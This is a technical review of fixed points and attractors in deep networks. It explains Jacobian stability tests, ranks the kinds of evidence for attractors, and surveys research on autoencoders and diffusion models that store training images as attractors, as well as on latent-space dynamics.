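# Evidence for attractors and fixed points in deep networks: autoencoders, recurrent networks and transformers

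## What a fixed point is and how to test a network for one

A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged. For example, squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards when the same function is applied repeatedly. Both concepts apply to a neural network when some part of it repeatedly takes its own output as input.

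Attractors entered the study of neural networks through models of memory, such as the network John Hopfield proposed in 1982. Each pattern stored in that network is an attractor, so the network restores a damaged copy of a pattern step by step. Neuroscientists have since used the same idea to explain how brain circuits hold a memory or a compass heading (Khona and Fiete, *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, 2021). In deep learning, Bai, Kolter and Koltun built networks whose output is a fixed point by design (*Deep Equilibrium Models*, 2019). Most networks in use today are not designed this way. Whether they still have attractors is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the state and the update.

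### Fixed points, attractors and the Jacobian test

The state x is usually a long list of numbers, and the update f turns each state into the next. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. It is an attractor if every state close enough to it converges to it under repeated updates, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to it. A fixed point need not be an attractor. Under the identity map, for example, every state is a fixed point, but none is an attractor because nearby states stay where they are.

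The function f(x) = tanh(2x), whose state is a single number, has both stable and unstable fixed points. (Tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1; many networks apply it inside their units.) The fixed points are where the curve crosses the line y = x, at 0 and at about ±0.9575. Starting from 0.1, repeated updates give 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936, and the values continue towards 0.9575. Close to a fixed point, each update multiplies the distance to that point by roughly the slope of the curve there. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small deviation roughly doubles with each update and the state moves away from 0. At 0.9575 the slope is about 0.17, so each update removes about five sixths of the remaining error. All positive starting values converge to 0.9575 and all negative ones to −0.9575, so the positive and negative numbers form two basins, with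 the unstable fixed point at 0 as the border between them.

A network's state may have thousands of numbers, so the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, takes the place of the slope. Close to a fixed point, multiplying a deviation by the Jacobian gives approximately the deviation after one more update. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the directions it does not turn (complex eigenvalues describe rotation along with the stretching). *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2020) gives the standard test, which is that a fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues there are below 1 in absolute value and is not an attractor if any is above 1. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius, so the test is whether the spectral radius is below 1.

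Some states can still converge to a fixed point that has an eigenvalue above 1. Under the map (x, y) → (x/2, 2y), states exactly on the x-axis converge to the origin and all others escape. This hardly matters in practice, because rounding errors make it rare for a computed state to reach a non-attracting fixed point, as Labovich (2026) points out in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. Researchers therefore have to search for unstable points numerically.

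If the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 in absolute value, the test is inconclusive. Both x − x³ and x + x³ have slope 1 at 0, but repeatedly applying the first moves small values very slowly towards 0, while repeatedly applying the second moves them away. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies the linear approximation. The theorem guarantees that a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearised version, but only if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1.

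How likely a fixed point is to be an attractor depends on the network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues offer a rough intuition: if each of the Jacobian's d eigenvalues independently had an even chance of falling below 1, a fixed point would be an attractor with probability 1/2^d, which is already less than one in a million for d = 20. Real eigenvalues don't follow this assumption. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, calculate that before training, the Jacobian of a very wide two-layer network with S-shaped units scales any direction by at most about 1/2. Fixed points in such a network are therefore attractors by default, and the 1/2^d estimate does not apply.

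Contraction is a stronger property than having an attractor. A contraction brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor below 1, so it has only one fixed point and every start leads there. The map tanh(2x) is not a contraction, since it pushes states near 0 apart. Checking for contraction requires the Jacobian's largest singular value at every state, not just at the fixed point. This value is the most that an update can stretch any small deviation, and it is never smaller than the spectral radius and can be much larger. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so the origin is an attractor. But the matrix turns the deviation (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is ten times as long, and the deviation takes eight updates to become shorter than it was at the start. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*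 (2026) reports a wide gap of this kind in a trained model. A network can therefore pass the eigenvalue test and still temporarily amplify a disturbance before damping it.

Some attractors are larger than a point. The map (x, y) → (x, y/2) halves y and leaves x unchanged, so every point on the x-axis is fixed and a state off the axis moves straight toward it. The axis is called a line attractor because it attracts as a whole, although no single point on it does. The eigenvalue along it is exactly 1. A line attractor can hold a continuous quantity in memory, because a state stays at the position along the line where the last input put it. But noise along the line accumulates, as Khona and Fiete note. In trained networks the eigenvalue along the line is usually only close to 1, and the "fixed points" on it are often slow points, which an update moves only slightly.

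A limit cycle is a closed sequence of states that attracts nearby states. If the sign of the earlier example is reversed, giving −tanh(2x), the state ends up alternating between 0.9575 and −0.9575. Each step has a length of about 1.9, so a test that looks for shrinking steps would fail to detect that the state has settled into a cycle. Both states are fixed points of the map that applies the update twice, and the Jacobian test applies to that map. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the same method for longer cycles.

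### Four procedures that go by the name of iteration

All of these definitions require a single map f, applied repeatedly. Researchers talk about iteration in four settings, one of which has no such map.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, often through a shorter internal code. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the input x and the output f(x). An autoencoder trained on images maps images to images of the same shape, so an experimenter can feed each output back in as the next input, although ordinary training does not do this. If training reduces the error to nearly zero, each training image is a fixed point to within that error. It may or may not attract nearby images, because the training objective constrains f only at the training images.

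A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a review, one item at a time, and combines each item with its current state: h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t). The map from one state to the next therefore depends on the word, and a state that is fixed under one word may change under another. A fixed point is defined only for a constant input. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, set the input to zero and look for states that do not change. Such a point is fixed only under that input, and it takes further work to show that it matters when the network is reading real words.

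The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" arrangement, each part first rescales the vector to a standard size, so only the vector's direction affects what the part computes. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to the vector at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

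A looped language model runs the same block of transformer layers several times before it predicts a token. One pass through the block is the map, and the state is the full set of token vectors. Some models use input injection, which feeds the embedded prompt into the block again at every pass, so each prompt has its own map and may have its own fixed point. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that at a fixed point of the block, the token vectors can still change from layer to layer, as long as they return to the same values at the end of every pass.

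An ordinary transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Layer 12 might leave a vector unchanged, but that vector then enters layer 13, which is a different function with different fixed points, if it has any. After the last layer, there is nothing left to apply. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, conclude that without shared weights it is "meaningless to talk about the limiting behavior in large depth".

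Any feedforward network can be formally rewritten so that it has a fixed point. Bai and colleagues prove that a stack of L layers is equivalent to a single map applied L times. The state becomes a list with one slot for each layer's output, and every update recomputes each slot from the slot before it. After L updates the list contains exactly the outputs of the ordinary forward pass, and further updates change nothing, so it is a true fixed point. Every starting state leads to it, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian are zero because each slot depends only on the one before. But every feedforward network has such a point, whether trained or random, so its existence is no evidence about what a network has learned. (Bai and colleagues used the construction to show that sharing weights does not reduce a network's expressive power.) In an ordinary stack researchers can still measure weaker properties,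 such as whether later layers change the vector less, or whether a disturbance at one layer has shrunk by the time it reaches another, but neither amounts to a fixed point in the strict sense.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Where a map exists, there are five kinds of evidence for an attractor, from weakest to strongest: steps that get smaller, many starting points that lead to the same endpoint, Jacobian eigenvalues that indicate stability, recovery from a deliberate disturbance, and an effect on the network's behavior.

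#### Shrinking steps

The easiest quantity to record is the relative change, which is the length of a step divided by the length of the state before it. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, count a token in the looped language model Huginn as converged once this ratio falls below 2% and stays there for as long as they observe it. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) instead requires the last steps to be less than a quarter as long as the first. Both cut-offs are conventions, and relative change has a more basic problem than the choice of cut-off.

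A state can pass a test for convergence while growing without limit. If the state starts at zero and every update adds the same nonzero vector v, the state after r updates is h_r = r·v. Each step is as long as v, and the state before it is r − 1 times as long, so the relative change is 1/(r − 1). This is 2% at step 51 and smaller from step 52 on, so a test with a 2% threshold would then count the state as converged. The cosine similarity between successive states is also 1 from h_1 on, because they all point in the same direction. Yet the map h → h + v has no fixed point.

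The absolute size of the step, or fixed-point residual, detects this case because it never falls below the length of v. But a small residual doesn't prove that the state is approaching a fixed point. The map f(x) = x + e^(−x) has no fixed point either, because it always adds something positive, but the amount it adds shrinks towards zero. Starting from 0, the state reaches about 6.9 after a thousand updates, when the step size is about 0.001, and 13.8 after a million. The residual can also be tiny when the state is starting to move away from an unstable fixed point. Under tanh(2x), which has an unstable fixed point at 0, a state at 0.000001 moves by only a millionth in its first update and takes about 17 updates to pass 0.1, but soon afterwards it reaches about 0.9575.

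Real architectures can behave much like the growing vector. Blayney and colleagues examined randomly initialised 12-layer looped models and found that in the pre-norm version without input injection, cosine similarity was high only because the residual stream grew without bound, making each layer's addition relatively small. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) describes a small trained model that always ran each block twice in training and up to six times afterwards. Over the extra passes, the direction of the residual stream settled while its length grew by about 9% per pass. The loss, which measures error in predicting the next token, rose from 2.92 to 4.06 in one training run and to 3.43 in another.

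Kolokolov counts a residual stream as converged in the sense that matters when its direction settles, arguing that later layers respond only to direction. That seems too generous. Direction alone is not a complete state, because an added vector turns a longer stream less. Growth by itself will therefore slow the turning, and a measure of direction alone cannot distinguish this slowing from convergence. This does not undermine the result for Huginn, which rescales its residual stream at every layer and so prevents this growth.

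Steps that don't shrink are also ambiguous. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes looped transformers whose state, for some inputs, oscillates within a small region without converging. Bai and colleagues saw transformers with shared weights fluctuate around a fixed point that a numerical solver could find much more easily.

#### The same endpoint from many starts

Running one input from many initial states is more informative, because it explores the map beyond a single path. Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if its long-run behaviour is the same from any start. For example, repeatedly applying x + 1 gives a value that always depends on the starting point, whereas repeatedly applying (x + 1)/2 converges to 1 from anywhere. To score a network, they restart it on one input from the end states reached on other inputs, then take the cosine similarity between the old and new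 endpoints. Cosine similarity can mislead here too. Under h → h + v, the states reached from any two starts become more nearly parallel while the distance between them stays the same, so the comparison should include distances.

A negative result is hard to interpret because starting points that lead to different endpoints may only lie in different basins of attraction. For example, iterating the map tanh(2x) can lead to either of two attractors, depending on the starting point.

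#### Jacobian eigenvalues

Eigenvalues below 1 come closest to proving that a state is an attractor, provided that the state is a fixed point. Jiang and Pehlevan list f(x) = x and the eigenvalue condition as separate requirements. Both are needed, as the map x + e^(−x) shows: its slope is between 0 and 1 at every positive x, but it has no fixed point. The eigenvalue test guarantees attraction only from some neighbourhood of the fixed point and does not show how large that neighbourhood is. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves a related limit, which it calls tail blindness. Measurements on a settled state do not constrain the path that led there or what the map does away from that path.

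#### Recovery from a disturbance

In a perturbation test, the experimenter changes the state and checks whether later updates undo the change. Changes of different sizes show how far the basin extends. In the tanh example, a state moved from 0.9575 to 0.4575 returns to 0.9575, but one moved to −0.0425 ends up at −0.9575. Radhakrishnan and colleagues test autoencoders this way by covering part of a training image or adding noise to it, and they count the image as recovered only if the final error is below 10⁻⁷.

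Khona and Fiete warn that recovery from a disturbance is necessary for an attractor but not sufficient, because a one-way projection onto a few dimensions also erases most disturbances without any recurrent dynamics. The same problem arises in stacks of different layers, where a layer may remove a disturbance only because its weights map that direction to near zero. For brain circuits, their decisive requirement is that the same set of states persist over time and across conditions, including after the removal of any input that could be holding the circuit in those states.

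#### An effect on behaviour

An attractor may pass all of these tests without affecting what the network does. Khona and Fiete describe an experiment on mice that links attractor states to behaviour. The mice had to remember for about a second which of two responses to make, and during the delay the activity in a premotor area moved towards one of two states. When the experimenters disturbed that activity, it sometimes returned to the state it had been approaching and sometimes jumped to the other one. When it jumped, the mouse made the wrong response.

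The equivalent test in an artificial network is to move a state from one basin into another and check whether the answer changes. A changed answer is not enough by itself, because disturbing almost any internal state can alter the output. The mouse result is persuasive because small disturbances faded and those that lasted ended at the other attractor.

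## Autoencoders that store their training images as attractors

If an autoencoder fits its training images almost perfectly, repeatedly feeding its output back in often leads to one of those images, even when the first input is a damaged image or pure noise. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019; first version 2018) described this effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended the work to more images and larger networks in 2020. Both papers study overparameterised networks, which have enough adjustable weights to fit every training image exactly.

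### Why an exact fit is not enough

An exact fit makes every training image a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor, because the training error doesn't constrain f near the images. If each image were a single number, the graph of f would have to cross the line y = x at every training value, but could cross at any slope.

A linear autoencoder, which multiplies the image by a matrix A, can fit its training images exactly, yet iterating it recovers none of them. Suppose there are fewer images than pixels and training starts from A = 0. Gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, then changes A only along directions spanned by the training images. The eigenvalues along those directions rise to 1, and the rest stay at 0. The trained network therefore leaves every weighted sum of training images unchanged and removes any other component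 of the input. A blend of two training photographs is as much a fixed point as either photograph. The set of all weighted sums is a higher-dimensional version of a line attractor.

Deep nonlinear networks behave differently. In the earlier paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, then iterated it from 1,000 evenly spaced starting points. After 1,111 iterations, most had reached individual training points. A single pass through a 14-layer network that had learned 20 handwritten digits turned arbitrary images into one of those 20.

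### The 500-image experiment

The main experiment of the 2020 paper used 500 photographs from ImageNet-64, a collection of images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The autoencoder had a depth of 10 and a width of 1,024 units, and each unit applied the function cos x − x. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, until the mean squared error was at most 10⁻⁸. They computed the Jacobian at each of the 500 images, and all its eigenvalues were below 1 in absolute value. Within the limits of a numerical check, this shows that all 500 images were attractors.

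The basins were large enough for iteration to recover training images that had been partly covered by coloured squares or random noise. It did so far more often than chance, even with half of the image corrupted. When it failed, it could end at a different training image with similar content. For these kinds of damage, the recovery rates were very close to those of a nearest-neighbour search, which returns the training image with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance. This match may not be general, because in a two-dimensional example with six training points, the basins looked quite different from the regions closest to each point.

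The same researchers looked for spurious attractors by iterating the network from 40,000 ImageNet test images, 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise, and found none. This is fairly strong evidence that few natural images lead to spurious attractors, because the search had at least a 95% chance of hitting any spurious basin that contained more than about one in 13,000 such images. It doesn't rule out fixed points that repel, because iteration almost never ends at them. On a line, a continuous map with two attracting fixed points always has another fixed point between them, like the repelling one at 0 in tanh(2x).

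Other networks in the same paper do have spurious attractors. These are autoencoders with 11 hidden layers of 256 units that learned 100 black-and-white images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. The clean result for ImageNet-64 therefore applies to one trained network and doesn't show a general advantage of autoencoders.

An autoencoder's attractors can be missed if only a single pass is examined. In a network that had stored 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, repeated passes turned unseen digits into training digits. After one pass, however, the network could appear to have learned something close to the identity map, because it copied 58,000 unseen digits reasonably well, with an average error of 0.0135.

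### How the number of attractors varies

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also varied the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), the optimiser and the size of the initial weights. Attractors appeared in every combination for which training reached the target loss, and they present this as evidence that the effect is general. However, the number of attractors varied widely between combinations. The table gives the number of training images, out of 100, that became attractors in the 11-layer CIFAR-10 networks. A dash means that the loss did not fall below 10⁻⁵ within a million passes through the data.

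| Optimiser | ReLU | Leaky ReLU | SELU | Swish | cos x − x | x + sin(10x)/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 28 | 34 | 10 | – | 5 | 19 |
| With momentum | 14 | 23 | 10 | – | 2 | 21 |
| With momentum and weight decay | – | – | 18 | – | 22 | – |
| RMSprop | 97 | 98 | 100 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Adam | 38 | 53 | 30 | 14 | 100 | 100 |

The 500-image network used Adam and the activation function cos x − x, one of the best combinations in the table. With Adam and ReLU, a far more common activation function, a network stored 38 images. The table uses a loss threshold of 10⁻⁵ because the optimisers without adaptive step sizes could not reach 10⁻⁸. Its training images are therefore further from being exact fixed points than those in the main experiment.

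The size of the initial weights also affects how many training images are stored as attractors, but not in a consistent direction. As the range of the initial weights grew from ±0.01 to ±0.15, the number fell from 78 to 13 with Adam and SELU but rose from 26 to 100 with cos x − x.

Depth helps more reliably. Among networks of width 512 that learned 100 MNIST digits, one with a single hidden layer stored no digits as attractors, while networks of depth 6, 16 and 31 stored 12, 49 and 99. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, so the network needs enough depth or downsampling for information to cross the whole image. The 2018 work includes a proof that linear convolutional networks with 3-by-3 filters need at least s − 1 layers to memorise images of s by s pixels.

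### Why training can produce attractors

There is a proof for the case of a single training image x, which the 2020 paper scales to length 1. The network has one hidden layer, f(z) = W₁φ(W₂z), where φ is the activation function. Suppose the initial weights have the special form W₁ = xuᵀ and W₂ = vxᵀ, for some vectors u and v. Gradient descent preserves this form, so throughout training

f(z) = x · uᵀφ(v xᵀz).

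Whatever the input, the output is a multiple of x. The Jacobian therefore has rank 1, which means that all its eigenvalues are zero except possibly one, whose direction is x itself. To find that eigenvalue, suppose also that the k hidden units start out identical, in which case they stay identical. An exact fit then requires k·u·φ(v) = 1, with u and v now standing for single numbers, and the slope of f along x is k·u·φ′(v)·v. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

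λ = φ′(v)·v / φ(v).

The image is an attractor if λ, the factor by which each update multiplies a small error, is between −1 and 1. For two sigmoid units (the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1) whose weights u and v both start at 1, training ends at v ≈ 0.929 and λ ≈ 0.263, so each update removes about three quarters of a small error. If φ(z) = z², λ is 2 whatever the weights are, so the network can fit the image exactly while nearby inputs still move away from it.

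The proof depends on the initial weights pointing along x, and the network can store a single image by always giving the same output. With several images, f has to preserve the differences between them to copy them all, which favours eigenvalues near 1, but it also has to shrink small differences around each one to attract nearby states.

Jiang and Pehlevan worked out how this conflict ends in sigmoid networks with one very wide hidden layer. At that width, training has an exact solution, in which the network adds a weighted combination of corrections to its untrained output. There is one correction per training image, and the weights depend on how similar the input is to each image. The outcome turns on the length r of the image vectors:

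- When r is small, the hidden units operate on the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid, so the network is almost linear. With n training images, n − 1 eigenvalues are then about 1, and attractors can fail to form. In simulations with ten-number inputs and 2, 5 or 8 examples, 10%, 40% and 70% of the eigenvalues were near 1, as the formula predicts.
- When r is large, each image mainly affects the output in its own neighbourhood. The greatest factor by which the trained network stretches any small deviation falls towards a limit of at most 1/2, so every training image becomes an attractor. Larger r also gave larger basins in the simulations.

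A network is in the near-linear case when roughly r < 2√d, where d is the number of values in an image. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as is common, r is at most √d. By this estimate, a two-layer sigmoid network trained on such images is in the near-linear case, where attractors may not form. The single-hidden-layer network that stored none of its 100 digits is consistent with this, although it used a different activation function.

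### The coin-flip estimate

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the attractors notable because of their 1/2^d estimate, which treats each eigenvalue as a coin flip. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, which has 12,288 values, the estimate gives odds of about one in 10^3,699, which greatly exaggerates how surprising the attractors are.

Part of the problem is the architecture. The 500-image network passes everything through layers of 1,024 units, so its Jacobian has rank at most 1,024, and at least 11,264 of the 12,288 eigenvalues are zero regardless of training. The single-image proof is more extreme, since only one eigenvalue is in question.

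The larger error is to treat the eigenvalues as independent. They all belong to one matrix and grow or shrink with its overall scale. In a large matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance s²/d, the eigenvalues spread over a disc of radius about s. If s is 0.9, they almost certainly all have magnitude below 1, and if s is 1.1, some almost certainly exceed 1. The probability of an attractor is therefore close to either 1 or 0, depending on the scale. In untrained sigmoid networks, the eigenvalues are well below 1 in magnitude, and Jiang and Pehlevan show that their bound on the stretching falls by a factor of four with each additional layer.

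The estimate also doesn't match the paper's own counts. The black-and-white CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 values each, so coin flips would make almost none of the 100 images an attractor, but the networks in the table stored between 2 and 100. The counts do support the remark's broader point that the training procedure matters as well as the architecture. With the same ReLU architecture and loss threshold, plain gradient descent stored 28 images and RMSprop stored 97.

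### Films and other sequences

Training a network to map each image to the next one in a sequence, and the last back to the first, stores the images as a cycle instead of as separate fixed points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*, at 128 by 128 pixels. Iterating the trained network from random noise played back the whole film, which shows that the frames form a limit cycle that attracts even starting points far from the frames.

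They also checked the eigenvalues for a smaller network that had learned two sequences, one counting up through ten handwritten digits and one counting down. The largest eigenvalue over a full cycle of ten updates was about 0.003 for each sequence, which corresponds to multiplying small errors by about 0.57 per update on average.

Storing images as a sequence takes a much smaller network than storing them separately. Storing 100 MNIST digits separately took a network of depth 31, but a network with one hidden layer of 512 units could store the same digits as a single cycle. One reason, based on a proof for a simplified case, is that the eigenvalue for the full cycle is the product of the factors for the individual steps, so some steps can amplify errors as long as others shrink them by more. Another likely reason is that a network that maps each image to a different one doesn't have to approximate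 the identity, which would push its eigenvalues towards 1.

### Comparison with Hopfield networks

Hopfield networks and these autoencoders are both associative memories, meaning that they retrieve a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The designer of a Hopfield network sets its weights by a rule that gives it an energy function with a local minimum at each stored pattern, and retrieval lowers the energy until it reaches a minimum. The autoencoder's attractors are a by-product of learning to copy its inputs, and nobody constructs an energy function for it. It also stores real-valued images, whereas the classical Hopfield network stores only binary patterns.

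A classical Hopfield network with d units can store about 0.138d patterns, according to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*. A network with one unit for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could therefore store about 108 patterns, while the autoencoder described above stored 2,000. But the autoencoder has roughly 40 million weights, or 20,000 per stored image, compared with about 2,800 distinct weights per pattern in the Hopfield network. The comparison is rough because Hopfield's limit applies to random binary patterns, but it gives no reason to think that autoencoders use their weights more efficiently. Newer Hopfield networks called dense associative memories use a steeper energy function and can store many more patterns than they have units. *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* reports that a new learning goal raised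 the capacity of even the classical design from 0.14 to 1.59 patterns per unit.

### Larger datasets and higher loss

All of these autoencoders learned at most a few thousand images, usually to a far lower error than practical training reaches. Iteration recovers far fewer images outside those conditions. Abitbul and Dar (2023), in *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?*, trained a 20-layer network on 25,000 small photographs to a loss of 10⁻⁴, then erased many pixels from the training images. Plain iteration recovered approximate versions of 0.8% to 7.6% of the images, depending on the pattern of erased pixels. Either most training images were not attractors, or their basins were too small to include the damaged versions.

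The network had still memorised a good deal. Abitbul and Dar also alternated between applying the autoencoder and estimating which pixels were missing, and this method recovered 45% to 57% of the same images. As a control, they tried it on images that their most closely fitted networks were not trained on. It recovered almost none, so the earlier recoveries were not simply due to a general ability to fill gaps. If iterating an autoencoder fails to recover its training images, that is therefore weak evidence that the network has not memorised them.

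An autoencoder can have its training images as attractors and still perform well on new images. The 2018 work includes a proof that, for any training set, some two-layer network has every training image as an attractor and reconstructs new data with an arbitrarily small average error. Such a network can match the identity function almost everywhere and flatten out only in tiny regions around the training images. The proof shows only that these networks exist, not that training finds them. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) argues that, in practice, autoencoders fall along a range between memorising and generalising.

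Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, offer some evidence about larger datasets. They differ from iterated autoencoders in that the map changes with the noise level. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, point out that a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly moves downhill on the energy function of a dense associative memory whose memories are the training images. At low noise, each image has its own valley. Two images share a single valley, at their average, once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds half the distance between them.

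Pham and colleagues then trained models on image collections of increasing size. With few images, the models mostly reproduced training images, which had large basins. With more images, the models repeatedly produced certain images that were not in the training set, which indicates spurious attractors. With even more images, nearly every output was different and the basins almost disappeared. Spurious attractors were most common at the transition, so in these models they were an early sign of generalisation.

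Training time affects memorisation as much as the number of images does. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small pictures of faces. Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the number of pictures, but near-copies of training images began to appear only after about 300 steps per picture, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and nearly ten million for 32,768. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the model, memorisation never occurs. If autoencoders follow a similar pattern, training on 500 images to a loss of 10⁻⁸ is close to ideal for producing attractors, and ordinary training on a large dataset would mostly stop long before they form.

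A model trained on a large dataset can still store particular images. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added noise to an image and used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, to remove it. In one run of 10,000 cycles, the image stayed close to a single furnished room for more than 2,000 cycles before it jumped to another room. Both rooms match pictures that earlier research had traced to duplicates in the training data. They are long-lived states and not attractors in the strict sense, because each cycle adds new random noise and the image can eventually escape.

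## Attractors in the latent space of ordinary autoencoders

Ordinary autoencoders are trained on far more images than the networks that stored their training sets as attractors, and they usually compress each image into a code too small to hold every detail. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Marco Fumero and colleagues look for attractors in these autoencoders and propose using the attractors to summarize what the weights store.

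An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns an image into a code z (the latent state), and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an image. One update decodes the code and encodes the resulting image, so f(z) = E(D(z)). The vector f(z) − z shows how the update moves a code, and Fumero and colleagues call the vectors at all codes the latent vector field.

Iterating on codes leads to the same attractors as iterating on images. If z is a fixed point of f, the autoencoder reproduces the decoded image exactly, and encoding that image gives z again. The Jacobians at the two points have the same nonzero eigenvalues because they are products of the same two matrices in opposite orders.

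Repeated updates can behave differently from a smooth flow along the arrows. For −tanh(2z), every arrow points towards 0 and a smooth flow would come to rest there, but each update jumps past 0 and the code ends up in a cycle.

### Good reconstruction without informative attractors

Suppose the code is a single number and f(z) = 0.98z. One pass changes the code by 2%, which is a squared error of only 0.04% of the code's squared size. But the errors compound, so the code shrinks by about half after 34 passes and by 99% after 228. Every starting code converges to 0, the only attractor.

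The map f(z) = 1.02z has an equally small error after one pass, but its codes grow without limit over repeated passes, so it has no attractor. If f(z) = z, every code is a fixed point and none attracts. The best linear autoencoder, which is equivalent to principal component analysis, is an example. It compresses data onto the directions in which they vary most and returns every code unchanged.

Three networks with nearly the same reconstruction quality can therefore have one attractor, none, or a continuum of fixed points that attract nothing from within the code space. This is possible because reconstruction quality measures only a single pass, and whether repeated passes converge to an attractor depends on the direction of the small errors that remain.

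### Sources of contraction

Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes f locally contracting, meaning it shrinks small deviations near the training examples. They attribute this to weight decay, data augmentation, the bottleneck and the initial weights.

Weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppose the encoder multiplies a number by a, the decoder multiplies it by b, and the data have variance 1. Training minimises (1 − ab)² + λ(a² + b²), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at ab = 1 − λ, so λ = 0.02 gives f(z) = 0.98z.

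A deep network's Jacobian can stretch a deviation by at most the product of the maximum stretch factors of its layers' weights, provided the activation function's slope is never steeper than 1. This is true of ReLU and tanh but not quite of GELU and SiLU, which the paper also lists. Weight decay lowers this product but can't push it far below 1 without ruining the reconstruction. If the autoencoder shrinks the distance between two images to c times its original value, its errors on the two must add up to at least 1 − c times the original distance.

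Data augmentation can have a similar effect. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy input and learns to return the clean original. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the noise has variance 1/49, the best possible denoiser multiplies its input by 1/(1 + 1/49), which is again 0.98.

The argument from the bottleneck is weaker. With a code of k numbers, the image-space Jacobian has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, but the bottleneck doesn't limit their size. In principal component analysis, the nonzero eigenvalues all equal 1, however small k is.

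Fumero and colleagues passed 1,000 samples of random noise through 12 untrained vision networks, with 10 random initialisations each. The outputs always had lower variance than the inputs. This suggests that the untrained networks may be contractive, but a map can reduce variance without being contractive. For example, a map that multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and another by 0.1 reduces the average variance from 1 to about 0.73 but pushes states apart along the first coordinate.

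Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, study a simpler class of networks, which use ReLU units without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its output). They draw each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. They prove that if σ² is below 1 and the network is deep enough, 0 is the only fixed point and every starting point converges to it, with a probability that approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

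They also derive a local threshold, σ² = 2, below which a very deep network of this kind shrinks small deviations around any given input and above which it amplifies some of them. He initialisation, a popular scheme for ReLU networks, sets σ² to exactly 2. By their formula for layers of equal width, a very wide ten-layer network at that setting stretches some deviations about 7.4-fold, so it isn't a contraction. PyTorch's default for linear layers corresponds to σ² = 1/3, well within the range the proof covers. Whether an untrained autoencoder contracts therefore depends on σ², which many users never check. When it does contract, the attractor carries no information about the data, because the network hasn't been trained on any.

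### A contraction has only one attractor

Fumero and colleagues state that iterating f has well-defined and unique solutions "if and only if" f is a contraction, and cite the Banach fixed-point theorem. The theorem proves only that contraction is sufficient for a single fixed point that every start approaches, and it isn't necessary. The matrix in the first section that stretches some deviations tenfold before shrinking them has such a point but isn't a contraction. The proof by Berlyand and colleagues doesn't require contraction either. It shows that each pass shortens every state, not that it brings every pair of states closer together.

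A contraction has only one fixed point, so a network with many attractors can contract only in separate regions around them. It must fail to contract somewhere between those regions, as tanh(2x) does around 0.

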